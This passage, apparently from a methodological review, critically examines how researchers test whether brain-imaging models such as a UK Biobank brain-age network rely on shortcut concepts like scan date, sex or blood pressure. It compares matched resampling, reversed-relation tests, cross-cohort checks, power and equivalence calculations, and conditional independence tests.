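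Compression methods other than this sparse autoencoder also helped. Principal component analysis, a standard way to compress data, reached 0.734 with 16 numbers, and an ordinary sparse autoencoder reached 0.737. A regression with 768 inputs trained on only about 740 people tends to pick up chance patterns, so almost any sensible compression should help. Only the regression added on top of the foundation model predicts Alzheimer's disease, so these results concern what the foundation model encodes rather than what it relies on to make a prediction.

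The seven features labelled as related to Alzheimer's disease are close to sufficient but hardly necessary, although Nerrise and colleagues describe them as both sufficient and necessary. The seven features reached an AUC of 0.720 on their own. Removing them lowered the AUC by only 0.017, so the remaining features could replace nearly everything they contributed.

Thirteen features labelled with other conditions, such as high blood pressure or depression, scored 0.507, which is no better than guessing. The researchers conclude that their method separates Alzheimer's disease from these conditions. However, 16 active features chosen at random scored only 0.574, so poor prediction is common among the features, not just these 13. The 13 might also be active too rarely to predict anything, so a fairer comparison would use features that are active equally often.

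The researchers chose the 16 features by how often they were active, without using the outcome. But they compared layers and settings by how well the features predicted the outcome in these same 926 people, and they report the best combination. Choosing the best combination this way could account for a lead of 0.012 over principal component analysis, especially as sampling variation alone gives an AUC of this kind a standard error of about 0.017. The researchers also used each person's latest available scan and don't mention excluding scans taken after the diagnosis. If they included such scans, part of the task was to recognise existing disease, which is easier than predicting it.

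The replication applied the same autoencoder to 1,266 scans from an Australian cohort. The 16 features' activity levels were similarly ranked in the two cohorts, with a reported correlation of 0.97. One might expect this of any two collections of brain scans processed in the same way. The features' age-adjusted correlations with diagnosis also agreed between the cohorts, at 0.89, which is more informative because it suggests that the features' clinical meaning is fairly stable. The prediction itself remains untested outside ADNI, because only 11 people in the Australian cohort went from mild impairment to Alzheimer's disease.

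## How is a model tested on people in whom the concept no longer predicts the outcome?

In an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, researchers keep the trained network and change the people they test it on, for example by picking a group in which blood pressure is unrelated to age. Unlike retraining, this tests the same network that the explanation describes.

Rane and colleagues ran the test on their brain-age model and found no significant increase in error for any of six concepts. They couldn't run it for the top concepts after age, which were scan date according to ICON and employment status according to the linear probes.

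### The brain-age model and its purpose

Rane and colleagues trained the model, a Simple Fully Convolutional Network, on scans of 10,000 UK Biobank participants without a neurological or psychiatric diagnosis. This design won a brain-age competition in 2019. On 5,000 other participants, its age predictions were off by an average of 2.89 years (the mean absolute error, or MAE). Ages in this group had a standard deviation of 7.5 years, so guessing the average age for everyone would have given an error of about 6 years. Three models in *A Cautionary Tale of Self-Supervised Learning for Imaging Biomarkers* (2026) had errors of 4.05 to 4.65 years in the same cohort, but were trained on only 4,000 people.

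ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the model's predictions to age and under 1% to all the other concepts together, leaving about 22% unexplained. But ICON can attribute variance to age when it comes from a shortcut, so the other concepts' low scores need a separate check.

Shortcuts matter here because they could distort the brain-age gap. *Attributing Cohen's d* (2026) gives the example of a 50-year-old whose age the model predicts as 55, a gap of five years. The model learns only from healthy people, so a large positive gap is supposed to mean that someone's brain looks older than a healthy brain of the same age. Researchers then compare the average gap in patients with that in matched controls.

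A small prediction error doesn't guarantee a useful gap. Two of the models in *A Cautionary Tale of Self-Supervised Learning for Imaging Biomarkers* were almost equally accurate, with errors of 4.56 and 4.65 years, but their gaps correlated at only 0.54. The two models would therefore often identify different people as having old-looking brains. *Attributing Cohen's d* adds that a model with a looser fit to its training data can separate patients from controls better than one with a tighter fit.

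A shortcut can create a false difference between patients and controls. Suppose a model adds one year to the predicted age whenever the scanner table was low, and the table was low for 80% of the patients and 20% of the controls. The patients' average gap between predicted and actual age will be 0.6 years larger even if the two groups' brains are identical. Recruiting more people would only make this false difference more statistically significant. If the percentages were reversed, the shortcut could hide a real effect of the disease.

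### Matched resampling

For each concept, Rane and colleagues drew two non-overlapping sets of people from the 16,661 participants they hadn't used for training. Within each two-year age bin, they took the same number of people for each set, following the age distribution of the original 5,000 test participants.

The OOD set also has equal numbers of people from each category of the concept within every age bin. If the concept is sex, half the people in every age bin are women, so sex no longer predicts age. For a continuous concept such as blood pressure, the categories are ranges of values.

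The control set kept the natural relation between the concept and age, a correlation of about 0.4 for systolic blood pressure and about 0.3 for sex and household income. The researchers ran the model on both sets and calculated

$$\Delta\text{MAE} = \text{MAE}_{\text{OOD}} - \text{MAE}_{\text{control}}$$

A positive value means that the model does worse when the concept no longer predicts age. A pair of sets was accepted only if the remaining correlation between the concept and age was below 0.03 and there were at least 200 people. The mean age also had to be within 0.05 years of the mean in the original test data, and the variance of age within 1%.

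The strict matching on age is necessary because brain-age models tend to predict too high an age for the youngest people and too low an age for the oldest, an effect known as regression towards the mean. *Federated Learning for MRI-based BrainAGE* (2025) fits a line to this trend and subtracts it before using the gap between predicted and actual age. Without matching, an OOD set with more people at either end of the age range would have larger errors whether or not the model used the concept.

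The same tendency allows the test to detect a proxy. Suppose a model overestimates age by three years for everyone aged 50–51 and underestimates it by three years for everyone aged 66–67. At 58–59, it overestimates by three years for half the people and underestimates by three years for the other half. It then adds a year to its estimate for people with high blood pressure and subtracts a year for people with low blood pressure. Each age bin contains 100 people.

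| Age | Control set: low / high blood pressure | OOD set: low / high | Average error with low / high, in years | Control MAE | OOD MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–51 | 70 / 30 | 50 / 50 | 2 / 4 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 58–59 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 3 / 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 66–67 | 30 / 70 | 50 / 50 | 4 / 2 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| All | 150 / 150 | 150 / 150 | | 2.73 | 3.00 |

In the control set, most young people have low blood pressure, and the model's adjustment brings their predicted ages closer to their true ages. It does the same for old people with high blood pressure. The OOD set contains fewer of these typical people and more people whose predictions it makes worse, so ΔMAE is +0.27 years.

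The example also shows that the test can miss a concept that biases the model's predictions. If the model's other errors were balanced at every age, as they are at 58–59, the average error would be 3 years in both sets and ΔMAE would be zero. Yet the model would still predict ages two years higher for people with high blood pressure than for people of the same age with low blood pressure. This would distort a comparison between patients and controls if the patients had higher blood pressure. Rane and colleagues accurately describe the test as a check for concepts that stand in for age, but a concept can distort the brain-age gap without standing in for age.

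The researchers could also keep the sign of the errors and, within each age bin, compare the average gap of people with high blood pressure to that of people with low blood pressure. In the example, the two averages would differ by two years at every age. This difference would show how far blood pressure could distort the researchers' comparison, but it wouldn't prove that blood pressure was a shortcut, since high blood pressure might really age the brain.

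For some concepts, the OOD and control sets also differ in their overall mix of categories. Balancing by sex hardly changes this mix, because about half the participants are women. But the most common income category contains 30% of participants, so equalising the categories makes rarer incomes more common in the OOD set than in the control set. If the model made larger errors for people with rarer incomes, regardless of age, ΔMAE would rise even if the model wasn't using income as a proxy for age. Giving the OOD set the control set's overall mix of incomes at every age would avoid this.

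### The six results and the two missing ones

Rane and colleagues tested the five concepts that ICON ranked highest at the prediction, apart from age, and the five that the linear probes ranked highest. Reaction time and blood pressure were on both lists, which left eight concepts.

| Concept | ICON score (rank) | Probe score (rank) | ΔMAE in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan date | 0.004 (1) | 0.001 | not possible |
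| Reaction time | 0.001 (2) | 0.082 (3) | +0.010 ± 0.022 |
| Frequency of alcohol use | 0.001 (3) | 0.007 | −0.031 ± 0.016 |
| Scanner table position | 0.001 (4) | 0.000 | −0.069 ± 0.029 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.001 (5) | 0.072 (5) | +0.038 ± 0.043 |
| Household income | 0.000 | 0.072 (4) | +0.024 ± 0.043 |
| Sex | 0.000 | 0.108 (2) | −0.002 ± 0.025 |
| Employment status | 0.000 | 0.360 (1) | not possible |

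The figures after ± are standard deviations across the five training runs. None of the six differences is statistically significant, and the smallest P value in any run was 0.07. The largest increase in error is 0.038 years, or about two weeks, for blood pressure, while the model is typically wrong by almost three years.

Table position shows the largest difference in either direction, and that difference is negative. The model did slightly better when table position was unrelated to age, whereas it should have done worse if it used table position as a proxy. The most likely explanation is that the two matched sets contain different people and so differ a little by chance. It is therefore hard to draw conclusions from the smaller positive differences for blood pressure and income.

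For sex and income, the results support ICON over a naive reading of the probes. Both concepts were among the probes' top five but had ICON scores that round to zero, and the model performed equally well when they were unrelated to age. For the other four concepts, the results don't favour either method's ranking. ICON placed alcohol use and table position in its top five, but their scores of about 0.001 imply that the test should find almost no reliance on them. The test's statistical power determines how large a reliance could have gone undetected.

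Since none of the six results was positive, the experiment also doesn't show that the procedure works when a shortcut is present. The binge-drinking network would make a good check, because retraining had already suggested that it relied on sex. Rane and colleagues report its accuracy only on participants with the natural correlation between sex and drinking. They could test the same network on people from the balanced sample, leaving out anyone in its training set. If it relied only on sex, its accuracy should fall from 60% to about 50%.

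The missing results matter more than two gaps in a table of eight would suggest. Employment status had by far the highest probe score, at 0.360, and it is the concept on which the two methods disagree most. To balance it, the researchers needed employed, retired and unemployed people in equal numbers at every age, but the youngest bins contained no retired participants. Scan date had the highest ICON score after age, and again some age bins had nobody in at least one category. (A conditional independence test, which doesn't need balanced sets, could include both concepts.)

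This problem will tend to affect the most suspicious concepts, because the more closely a concept follows age, the more useful it is as a shortcut and the fewer people there are whose age doesn't match it. If everyone retired on their 60th birthday, retirement would be an excellent clue to whether someone was over 60, but there would be no retired people under 60 or working people over 60 to test the model on.

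A partial test might still be possible for employment. Only 6% of participants were unemployed, so one could group them with the employed and compare retired people with everyone else, using only the ages at which both groups are reasonably common. The control set would need the same age range. This test couldn't show whether the model used retirement to distinguish 45-year-olds from 68-year-olds, but it would be better than no test. Another option would be to weaken the correlation as far as the data allow and see whether the error rises at all.

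Scan date may also affect the predictions for a reason unrelated to the scanner. UK Biobank recruited its participants between 2006 and 2010, almost all of them aged 40 to 69, and the scans in this dataset date from 2014 to 2019. Practically nobody could have been 40 when they were scanned, yet the ages in the dataset run from 40 to 70, so they appear to be ages at recruitment. If so, two people who joined on the same day at 55 would have the same recorded age, even if one was scanned five years later and the other nine years later. The person scanned later should look older, and the model would give them different predictions because of real ageing. Using age at the scan instead would remove this effect, and any remaining dependence on scan date would be more worrying.

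### Reversing the relation instead of removing it

Researchers can make the test harsher by choosing people in whom the relation between the concept and the outcome is reversed. In the invented example, 70 of the 100 youngest people would have high blood pressure and 70 of the 100 oldest would have low blood pressure. The average error would be 3.27 years. This is 0.53 years above the control set, twice the increase in the balanced set.

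The factor of two holds generally for a concept and an outcome with two categories each. Suppose a share m of the test participants fit the pattern in the training data, that the model is right for a proportion p of them, and that it is right for a proportion q of the others. Its accuracy is

$$A(m) = m\,p + (1-m)\,q$$

Balancing changes m to ½, which lowers accuracy by (m − ½)(p − q). Reversing changes m to 1 − m, which lowers accuracy by twice as much, (2m − 1)(p − q). Both falls are larger when the original relation is stronger. If the categories are equally common, a correlation of 0.3 means that m is 0.65, and balancing lowers accuracy by only 15% of the difference between p and q. With a correlation of 0.9, reversing lowers it by 90% of that difference.

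Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, used reversal to study networks that distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. They trained the networks on sets from the ADNI cohort in which most patients were of one sex and most healthy people were of the other, then tested them on sets with the opposite arrangement. They did the same for race, comparing Black and White participants. They compared these networks with baselines for which the proportions were similar in training and testing.

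The networks trained on sex-biased data did markedly worse than the baseline, especially at recognising Alzheimer's disease. Accuracy generally rose for the combinations of sex and diagnosis that were common in training and fell for the rare ones. This pattern is better evidence of a shortcut than the overall drop in accuracy, because a network that had only learned less about the disease would probably do worse in every group.

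The fall was smaller for race, but this doesn't show that race is a weaker shortcut, because ADNI had too few Black participants for the researchers to make the training and test sets as different as they had for sex. One of their two network designs also did particularly badly on Black patients with Alzheimer's disease, and they suggest this may be because it was trained on too few of them.

A shortage of examples could explain part of the result for sex too. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, a follow-up by Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), reports that a similar biased training set contained 174 healthy women and 140 men with Alzheimer's disease, but only 4 healthy men and 2 women with the disease. A network might fail on women with Alzheimer's disease because it uses sex as a shortcut, or because its training data included so few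 of them. Training another network on men alone would help to separate these explanations. It couldn't learn sex as a shortcut, so any difficulty with female patients would have to come from the lack of examples.

For its main test, the follow-up used a balanced mix of the sexes within each diagnosis instead of reversing the relation. The researchers measured worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of sex and diagnosis. It was lower for the biased network than for one with more balanced training data. A balanced test set can therefore be enough to reveal a shortcut if one looks at the groups separately. In terms of the formula, the researchers estimated p and q directly instead of relying on an average of the two.

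They also trained a linear probe to read sex from both networks. Its AUC was 0.79 for the biased network and 0.76 for the balanced one, so probing would have barely revealed the difference in the two networks' performance.

### When removing the relation seems to have no effect

The results in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) seem at first to show that balancing is too mild a test. Müller and Berens trained networks to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, on chest X-rays. In the training data, 95% of the images showed either a man with the condition or a woman without it. A standard network had an AUC of 0.79 both on the ordinary test set and on a set in which sex and effusion were unrelated. Its problem became obvious only on a set in which the relationship was reversed, where the AUC dropped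 to 0.46.

But the 95% pattern existed only in the training images, which the researchers had selected to create it. They used the dataset's standard test images unchanged, so switching from the ordinary test set to the balanced one removed only whatever relation existed naturally. Measuring the full effect of balancing would require starting from a test set with the same strong relation as the training data.

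*MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) had such a set. Its networks classified people as under 51 or over 57 from a single slice of a brain scan. The scans came from UK Biobank and NAKO, a German national cohort. In the training data, 90% of each age group came from one sex and 90% from one cohort. The table compares the results of both studies, including those for networks trained after the researchers had balanced the groups by repeating the rare combinations in the training data.

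| Network | Ordinary or training-like test set | Relation removed | Relation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, standard training (AUC) | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Effusion, rebalanced training (AUC) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Age group, standard training (accuracy) | 96.3% | 70.2% | 27.2% |
| Age group, rebalanced training (accuracy) | 91.8% | 87.3% | 81.9% |

In the brain scans, removing the relation cut accuracy by 26 percentage points, and reversing it made the network wrong nearly three times out of four. The fall can't be divided between sex and cohort, because Fay and colleagues changed both relations at once. To separate the two effects, they would need a test set that reversed one relation and left the other unchanged.

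The rebalanced networks are a useful control for reversed tests because a reversed set consists mostly of unusual people, who might be hard for any model to classify. For example, a 50-year-old with very high blood pressure may have a brain that resembles a 60-year-old's, and a brain-age model that overestimates this person's age might be working as intended. In these two studies, the rebalanced networks still did well on the reversed sets. The unusual cases were therefore not especially difficult, and most of the standard networks' failure came from what they had learned.

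A model that fails badly on a reversed set may still use more than the shortcut. In the X-ray study, a network that recognised sex perfectly and ignored the lungs would have an AUC of 0.05 on the reversed set, since 95% of its predictions would be wrong. The standard network's AUC was 0.46, which suggests that it also used real signs of fluid, but that the misleading information about sex largely cancelled them out.

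These experiments used much stronger relations than those in the brain-age data. If both categories are equally common, a 95% match corresponds to a correlation of 0.9, and a 90% match to 0.8. The strongest relation that Rane and colleagues managed to remove was about 0.4, which corresponds to a 70% match. A clue that is right 70% of the time improves a network's predictions less than one that is right 90% of the time, so the network may learn to rely on it less.

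Müller and Berens trained networks on data with different degrees of matching and tested them all on the reversed set. For sex in chest X-rays, several methods of discouraging the shortcut already helped when the match was between 70% and 85%. For an artificial filter applied to retinal scans, improvements appeared only at around 90%. How strong a relation must be to cause a problem therefore depends on the concept and the task, and a correlation of 0.4 can't be assumed safe.

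For brain age, a reversed test would often be impossible. It would need retired people to make up most of each of the youngest age bins, and Rane and colleagues couldn't find enough to make up a third. A reversed test for sex would be feasible in a cohort of this size and would double any effect.

### Why a new hospital is a poor test of one concept

Researchers often test a medical model on scans from another hospital or cohort. This is a sensible way to find out whether the model will work there, but it provides much less evidence about any single concept, because the scanners, the patients' ages and illnesses, and the image processing may all change at once.

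Sharifian, Azimi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating MRI Domain Shift in Sex Classification*, trained three kinds of network to tell men from women in IXI, a collection of brain scans of healthy people from three London hospitals. The networks were 93% to 95% accurate on other IXI scans. On scans from OASIS3, a study of older adults that includes people with Alzheimer's disease, all three put everyone in the same class and were right 50% of the time.

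The result doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that the networks had relied entirely on artifacts of the dataset instead of anatomy. An artifact present in every IXI scan can't help a network separate the men in IXI from the women. To be right 95% of the time, the networks must have used something that differed between the sexes. It could have been an artifact if, say, one hospital had scanned mostly men, but it could also have been anatomy that the networks measured in a way that didn't carry over to the new scans.

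The AUCs partly support this second possibility. Two of the networks had AUCs of 0.61 and 0.72 on OASIS3, so their outputs still tended to rank the sexes in the right order. If the new scans are brighter overall, for example, every output might move in the same direction and end up on one side of the cut-off, even though the network still detects some of the difference between the sexes. A uniform shift can't explain the third network's AUC of 0.28, which means it ranked the sexes backwards more often than not.

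Sharifian and colleagues then used ComBat, a statistical method that adjusts the brightness of each voxel so that its average and spread are similar in both datasets. After they trained one of the networks on the adjusted IXI scans, its balanced accuracy on OASIS3 rose from 50% to 61%. The adjustment may have removed some effects of age and illness as well as those of the scanner, because the people in OASIS3 are older and some of them are ill, which also changes the average brightness of many voxels. The improvement may therefore not be due to removing scanner effects alone.

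A sex classifier can stay accurate in a new cohort. A network in *Three-dimensional end-to-end deep learning for brain MRI analysis* was trained on 34,918 UK Biobank participants and still recognised sex well in three outside cohorts, including IXI. The researchers restricted every cohort to roughly the same ages, 40 to 70, which removed one difference between them. Other differences remained, including the share of women, which ranged from 39.8% to 62.9%. The researchers also tested the network on 12,472 people from a UK Biobank centre left out of training. This changed the site but kept the study and age range the same, so a fall in accuracy there would have been easier to interpret.

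Good performance in a new cohort doesn't show that a model ignores a concept either. In *OpenMAP-BrainAge* (2025), a brain-age model had an average error of 3.54 years among healthy people in AIBL, an Australian cohort, compared with 3.87 years in the original data. Blood pressure rises with age in Australia as it does elsewhere, so a model that used it as a proxy for age would also have had a low error in AIBL.

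The error also depends on who is in the cohort. The correlation between predicted and actual age fell from 0.82 to 0.76 in AIBL, even though the average error also fell. This can happen when people in the new cohort are closer together in age, because there is less variation to predict and less room for large mistakes. Most of the other models compared had errors 0.14 to 0.61 years larger in AIBL. Even the smallest of these changes is twice the largest difference that Rane and colleagues found between their matched sets, so the other effects of changing cohorts could easily hide an effect of the size they were looking for.

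A new hospital is more useful if researchers apply matched resampling within it, drawing both the OOD set and the control set from its patients. The scanner and image processing are then the same for both sets. This works for concepts that vary from patient to patient, such as sex or blood pressure, but not for the scanner itself if the hospital has only one. The clearest test of the scanner's effect would be to scan the same people on two scanners a few days apart. Their age, sex and health would hardly change in between, so a consistent shift in their predicted ages would have to come from the scanning.

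## What follows when a test finds nothing, or only a very small effect?

A test that finds no significant effect rules out only the effects it would probably have detected. When a test finds a very small effect, the predictions do depend on the concept, but that may be a dependence the model should have. Both results occurred with the brain-age model. In the matched-resampling test, Rane and colleagues found no significant increase in error for any of six concepts. Using a more sensitive test on all eight concepts, they found that the predictions depend slightly on three, including how often people drink alcohol.

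### What the resampling test could have missed

A test's power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. Here, power depends on the number of people in each set and on how much the model's errors vary from person to person. If the errors follow a bell curve, an MAE of 2.89 years implies that the absolute errors have a standard deviation of about 2.2 years. With n people in each set, the difference between the two MAEs has a standard error of about 2.2 × √(2/n) years.

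Because they tested six concepts, Rane and colleagues divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by six and required a P value below 0.0083. This is the Bonferroni correction, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. To be detected 80% of the time at this threshold, a difference has to be about 3.5 standard errors:

$$\Delta\text{MAE}_{80\%} \approx 3.48 \times 2.18 \times \sqrt{2/n}$$

The paper gives the size of the sets only as at least 200 people, and the pool of 16,661 limits it to 8,330.

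| People per set | Smallest ΔMAE detected 80% of the time | Years the model would have to add per standard deviation of blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.76 years | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 years | 1.6 |
| 2,000 | 0.24 years | 1.2 |
| 8,330 | 0.12 years | 0.6 |

The last column shows how much reliance on the concept the difference in error implies. Suppose the model adds w years to its prediction for each standard deviation of blood pressure, and blood pressure correlates with age at ρ = 0.4. Suppose also that the predictions rise by only 0.75 years per year of actual age, which is typical of a model with an R² of 0.75. The predictions then fall short by d = 1.9 years for each standard deviation of age. Breaking the link between blood pressure and age increases the variance of the errors by 2wρ(d + wρ), from which one can calculate the rise in MAE.

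The sets were probably much larger than 200 for at least one concept. The smallest P value in any training run was 0.07, and the reported averages and standard deviations imply that no run had a difference of more than about 0.12 years. A difference that small gives a P value of 0.07 only if each set has roughly 2,000 people or more. Even with sets that large, if the model added a year per standard deviation of blood pressure, the test would miss the effect about four times in ten, and somewhat more often in practice because Rane and colleagues required a significant result in all five training runs.

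The test has almost no power for concepts only weakly related to age. If the correlation is 0.1, adding a year per standard deviation raises the MAE by about 0.04 years, which is too small to detect reliably with any sample from this pool. An average can also hide strong reliance in a minority of scans. For example, the lens planted in 40% of melanoma photographs changed accuracy by only 1.3 points.

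### Supporting a claim of no effect

An ordinary test assumes that there is no difference, and a small or noisy study tends not to reject that assumption. An equivalence test assumes instead that the difference is at least as large as some margin, which the researchers choose before they see the data. They then run two one-sided tests, one against a positive difference at least as large as the margin and one against a negative difference at least that large. If they can reject both at the 5% level, they have evidence that the true difference is smaller than the margin. Equivalently, they can check whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin on both sides of zero.

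Rane and colleagues don't report an equivalence test. For blood pressure, ΔMAE was +0.038 years, and with 2,000 people per set the 90% interval would run from about −0.08 to 0.15. That would support a claim that the difference is below 0.2 years, but not that it is below 0.1. With 200 people per set, the interval would run from about −0.32 to 0.40 and support neither claim. If the true difference were zero, the researchers would need about 8,100 people per set, practically the whole pool, to have an 80% chance of showing that it is below 0.1 years.

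Even a margin of 0.2 years, for a model that is typically wrong by almost three years, would allow the model to add about a year to its predictions per standard deviation of blood pressure. If a study's patients had blood pressure half a standard deviation higher than the controls, this would create a half-year difference in the brain-age gap. It therefore makes more sense to set the margin in terms of how far the concept shifts predictions among people of the same age. The conditional independence test addresses this shift directly.

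### Testing what is left after age and the other concepts

Two variables are conditionally independent if neither provides any further information about the other once certain other variables are known. Rane and colleagues tested whether predicted age is independent of each concept given actual age and the other seven concepts. They used the generalised covariance measure, which Shah and Peters (2018) proposed in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*.

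The method fits two regressions. One predicts the model's output ŷ from the variables held fixed, z, and the other predicts the concept c from the same variables. For each person, it multiplies what the two regressions failed to predict:

$$R_i = \big(\hat{y}_i - \hat{f}(z_i)\big)\big(c_i - \hat{g}(z_i)\big), \qquad T = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\bar{R}}{\operatorname{sd}(R)}$$

If people who drink more than expected from their age, income and so on also tend to get higher predictions than expected, most of the large products are positive and T is far from zero. If the two variables are conditionally independent and the regressions are good enough, T follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so its square, χ², should average about 1.

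The regressions don't have to be perfect. Shah and Peters show that the product of their mean squared errors has to shrink faster than 1/n, so each may improve fairly slowly as the sample grows. But the test can give a false positive when both regressions miss the same pattern. Suppose a curved effect of age, which neither regression captures, makes up 5% of the variance in each set of residuals. The residuals will then correlate at 0.05 even if the model ignores the concept, and with the 3,738 people in this test, χ² will be around 10. He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, also trace false positives in tests of this family to errors in the regressions. Rane and colleagues used random forests, which can fit curves, but don't report how well the forests fitted the data.

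Any version of the method needs an assumption of this kind. Shah and Peters prove that if a test keeps its false alarms below 5% for every possible distribution with a continuous z, it detects any real dependence at most 5% of the time. In an example from He and colleagues, two variables both depend on the thirtieth decimal place of a third. The two look strongly related, and no realistic regression on the third variable would explain why, but they are independent given that variable. A researcher therefore has to assume that predictions and concepts vary reasonably smoothly with age, which seems safe here.

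The test can also miss a real dependence because it averages the products over everyone. If the model added a year for men who drink often and subtracted a year for women who do, the products would roughly cancel. The same would happen if the model responded the same way to a scanner table unusually far in either direction.

### The results for the eight concepts

The table gives the average χ² over the five training runs and the largest P value in any run. The last column roughly estimates the correlation between the residuals as the square root of χ²/n.

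| Concept | χ² | Largest P | Correlation left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan date | 89.30 | < 0.001 | 0.15 |
| Frequency of alcohol use | 28.99 | < 0.001 | 0.09 |
| Reaction time | 19.15 | < 0.001 | 0.07 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 10.89 | 0.0065 | 0.05 |
| Household income | 8.06 | 0.011 | 0.05 |
| Employment status | 6.41 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Sex | 2.40 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Scanner table position | 1.87 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

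With eight tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/8, or 0.00625. Scan date, alcohol use and reaction time are significant at that threshold, and they are also the three concepts ICON ranks highest after age. Rane and colleagues take this as a sign that even ICON's tiny scores reflect real dependencies. They add that neither validation test flagged income, sex or employment, the three concepts that only the probes had ranked highly.

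This division depends on the choice of correction. Blood pressure misses the Bonferroni threshold by 0.00025, and only because of its worst training run. A χ² of 10.89 in a single run would give a P value of about 0.001. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni's but is less strict. It compares the smallest P value with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7 and so on, stopping at the first failure. Under Holm's method, the P value has to be below 0.01 for blood pressure and below 0.0125 for income, and both pass. Five of the eight concepts would then be significant, including one that only the probes had ranked highly.

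The agreement with ICON is also only partly independent evidence. At the prediction layer, ICON adds the concepts to a regression after age and records how much more of the variance each one explains. The covariance test checks whether a very similar quantity is larger than chance would produce, using the same model's predictions for a subset of the same people. Its results nearly reproduce ICON's scores. Age leaves about 23% of the variance in the predictions unexplained, and multiplying this by the test's squared correlations gives 0.005 for scan date, 0.002 for alcohol use and 0.001 for reaction time, compared with ICON's 0.004, 0.001 and 0.001. The match makes it unlikely that these scores are noise, but a flaw in the data would affect both methods.

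The two validation tests are consistent, even though the resampling test found nothing for alcohol use or reaction time. Among people of the same age, the predictions have a standard deviation of about three years, so a correlation of 0.09 means that the predicted age shifts by roughly 0.3 years, or three months, per standard deviation of alcohol use. For blood pressure the shift is about two months. By the earlier calculation, shifts this small would raise the MAE in the resampling test by only 0.03 years, which would take well over 100,000 people per set to detect. The covariance test is far more sensitive, with an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.06 in any one run.

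The null results need the same caution as before. Table position correlates with scan date at about 0.5, so holding scan date fixed removes some of the variation in table position and makes any dependence on it harder to detect. For employment, the covariance test gives a P value where matched resampling was impossible. But because the youngest age groups include no retired participants, the test provides little evidence about whether the model uses retirement to tell young from old.

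### Related tests

*Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) proposes the partial confounder test. The test first estimates how the concept varies with the outcome, then shuffles the concept's values among people in a way that preserves this relation. If the outcome is age and the concept is blood pressure, for example, two people of similar age are more likely to swap values than a young and an old person. If the predictions follow the real values more closely than they follow nearly all the shuffled sets, they depend on the concept beyond its link with the outcome. The test requires a good model of how the concept relates to the outcome, but no assumption about the distribution of the predictions, which is often irregular.

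In Spisak's simulations with 1,000 people, the test detected a concept that contributed about 4% of the variance in the predictions at least 94% of the time. With 100 people, the concept had to contribute about 12% for the test to detect it 75% to 98% of the time. Many clinical samples are closer to 100 people, so a null result from one of them would not rule out a dependence far larger than any in the brain-age model.

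Spisak also tested a model that predicts autism diagnosis from brain activity, using data from 866 people. The imaging centre explained 1.9% of the variance in the diagnosis but 16.9% of the variance in the predictions, more than the diagnosis did (12.6%). After correction with ComBat, the centre still explained 5% of the variance in the predictions, and the test still found a significant dependence (P = 0.009). These effects are large enough to matter under any reasonable threshold.

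There is also a full confounder test, which checks whether the predictions still follow the outcome once the concept is held fixed. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* applied both tests to UK Biobank data. A significant result in the partial test is evidence of bias, while in the full test it is evidence that the concept doesn't account for all of the link between the predictions and the outcome. The full test would suit the binge-drinking network. Sex has only two values in the data, so one could check whether the network's outputs differ between drinkers and controls among the men, and again among the women. This would show whether the original network had learned anything beyond sex, without training a new one.

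Simnacher, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Nonparametric Conditional Independence Tests for Images*, test the scan instead of a model's prediction. They use a network to reduce each scan to a list of numbers, then test whether these numbers are related to a trait once confounders are held fixed. They prove that the network must not learn from the trait values of the people being tested, or it may create the dependence being tested for. If a scan contains no further information about a concept, no model that uses only the scan can depend on that concept either. They confirmed earlier null results about brain structure and personality in a larger sample from UK Biobank. But the test can miss information that the network discards, so a null result from this test also needs an equivalence margin.

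### When a dependence is a shortcut

A link between predicted age and alcohol use among people of the same age may mean that the model works. If heavy drinking ages the brain, a 55-year-old who drinks heavily should get a higher prediction than one who doesn't, and the brain-age gap is meant to measure such differences. Researchers deliberately look for them; *Accelerated MRI-predicted brain ageing and its associations with cardiometabolic and brain disorders*, for example, analysed scans of 21,382 UK Biobank participants. If predictions for people of the same age were independent of every aspect of their health, the gap would be useless as a marker of disease.

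Slow reactions might result from an ageing brain, and high blood pressure might cause the brain to age. The test can't distinguish these possibilities from an error in how the model estimates age from the scan. For instance, if people who drink often also moved more in the scanner, the resulting blur might make their brains look older. The predictions would then depend on alcohol use in the same way, but the gap between predicted and actual age would partly measure movement.

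To be a shortcut, a concept must also help the model predict age in the training data, which the covariance test doesn't measure. The resampling test comes closer to measuring this, but neither test can show whether the concept is linked to age through real changes in the brain.

Interpreting a dependence requires knowledge about the concept. The height of a scanner table doesn't affect how the brain ages, so if the predictions depended on it, that would be a flaw in the model or the data, however small the effect. In Spisak's analysis of a model that predicts intelligence from brain activity, the predictions depended on both the participants' age and the stage of the study at which they were scanned (P < 0.0001 for each). Age affects the brain, so the dependence on age could be partly biological, but the dependence on study stage could be biological only if the kind of people recruited changed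 over time.

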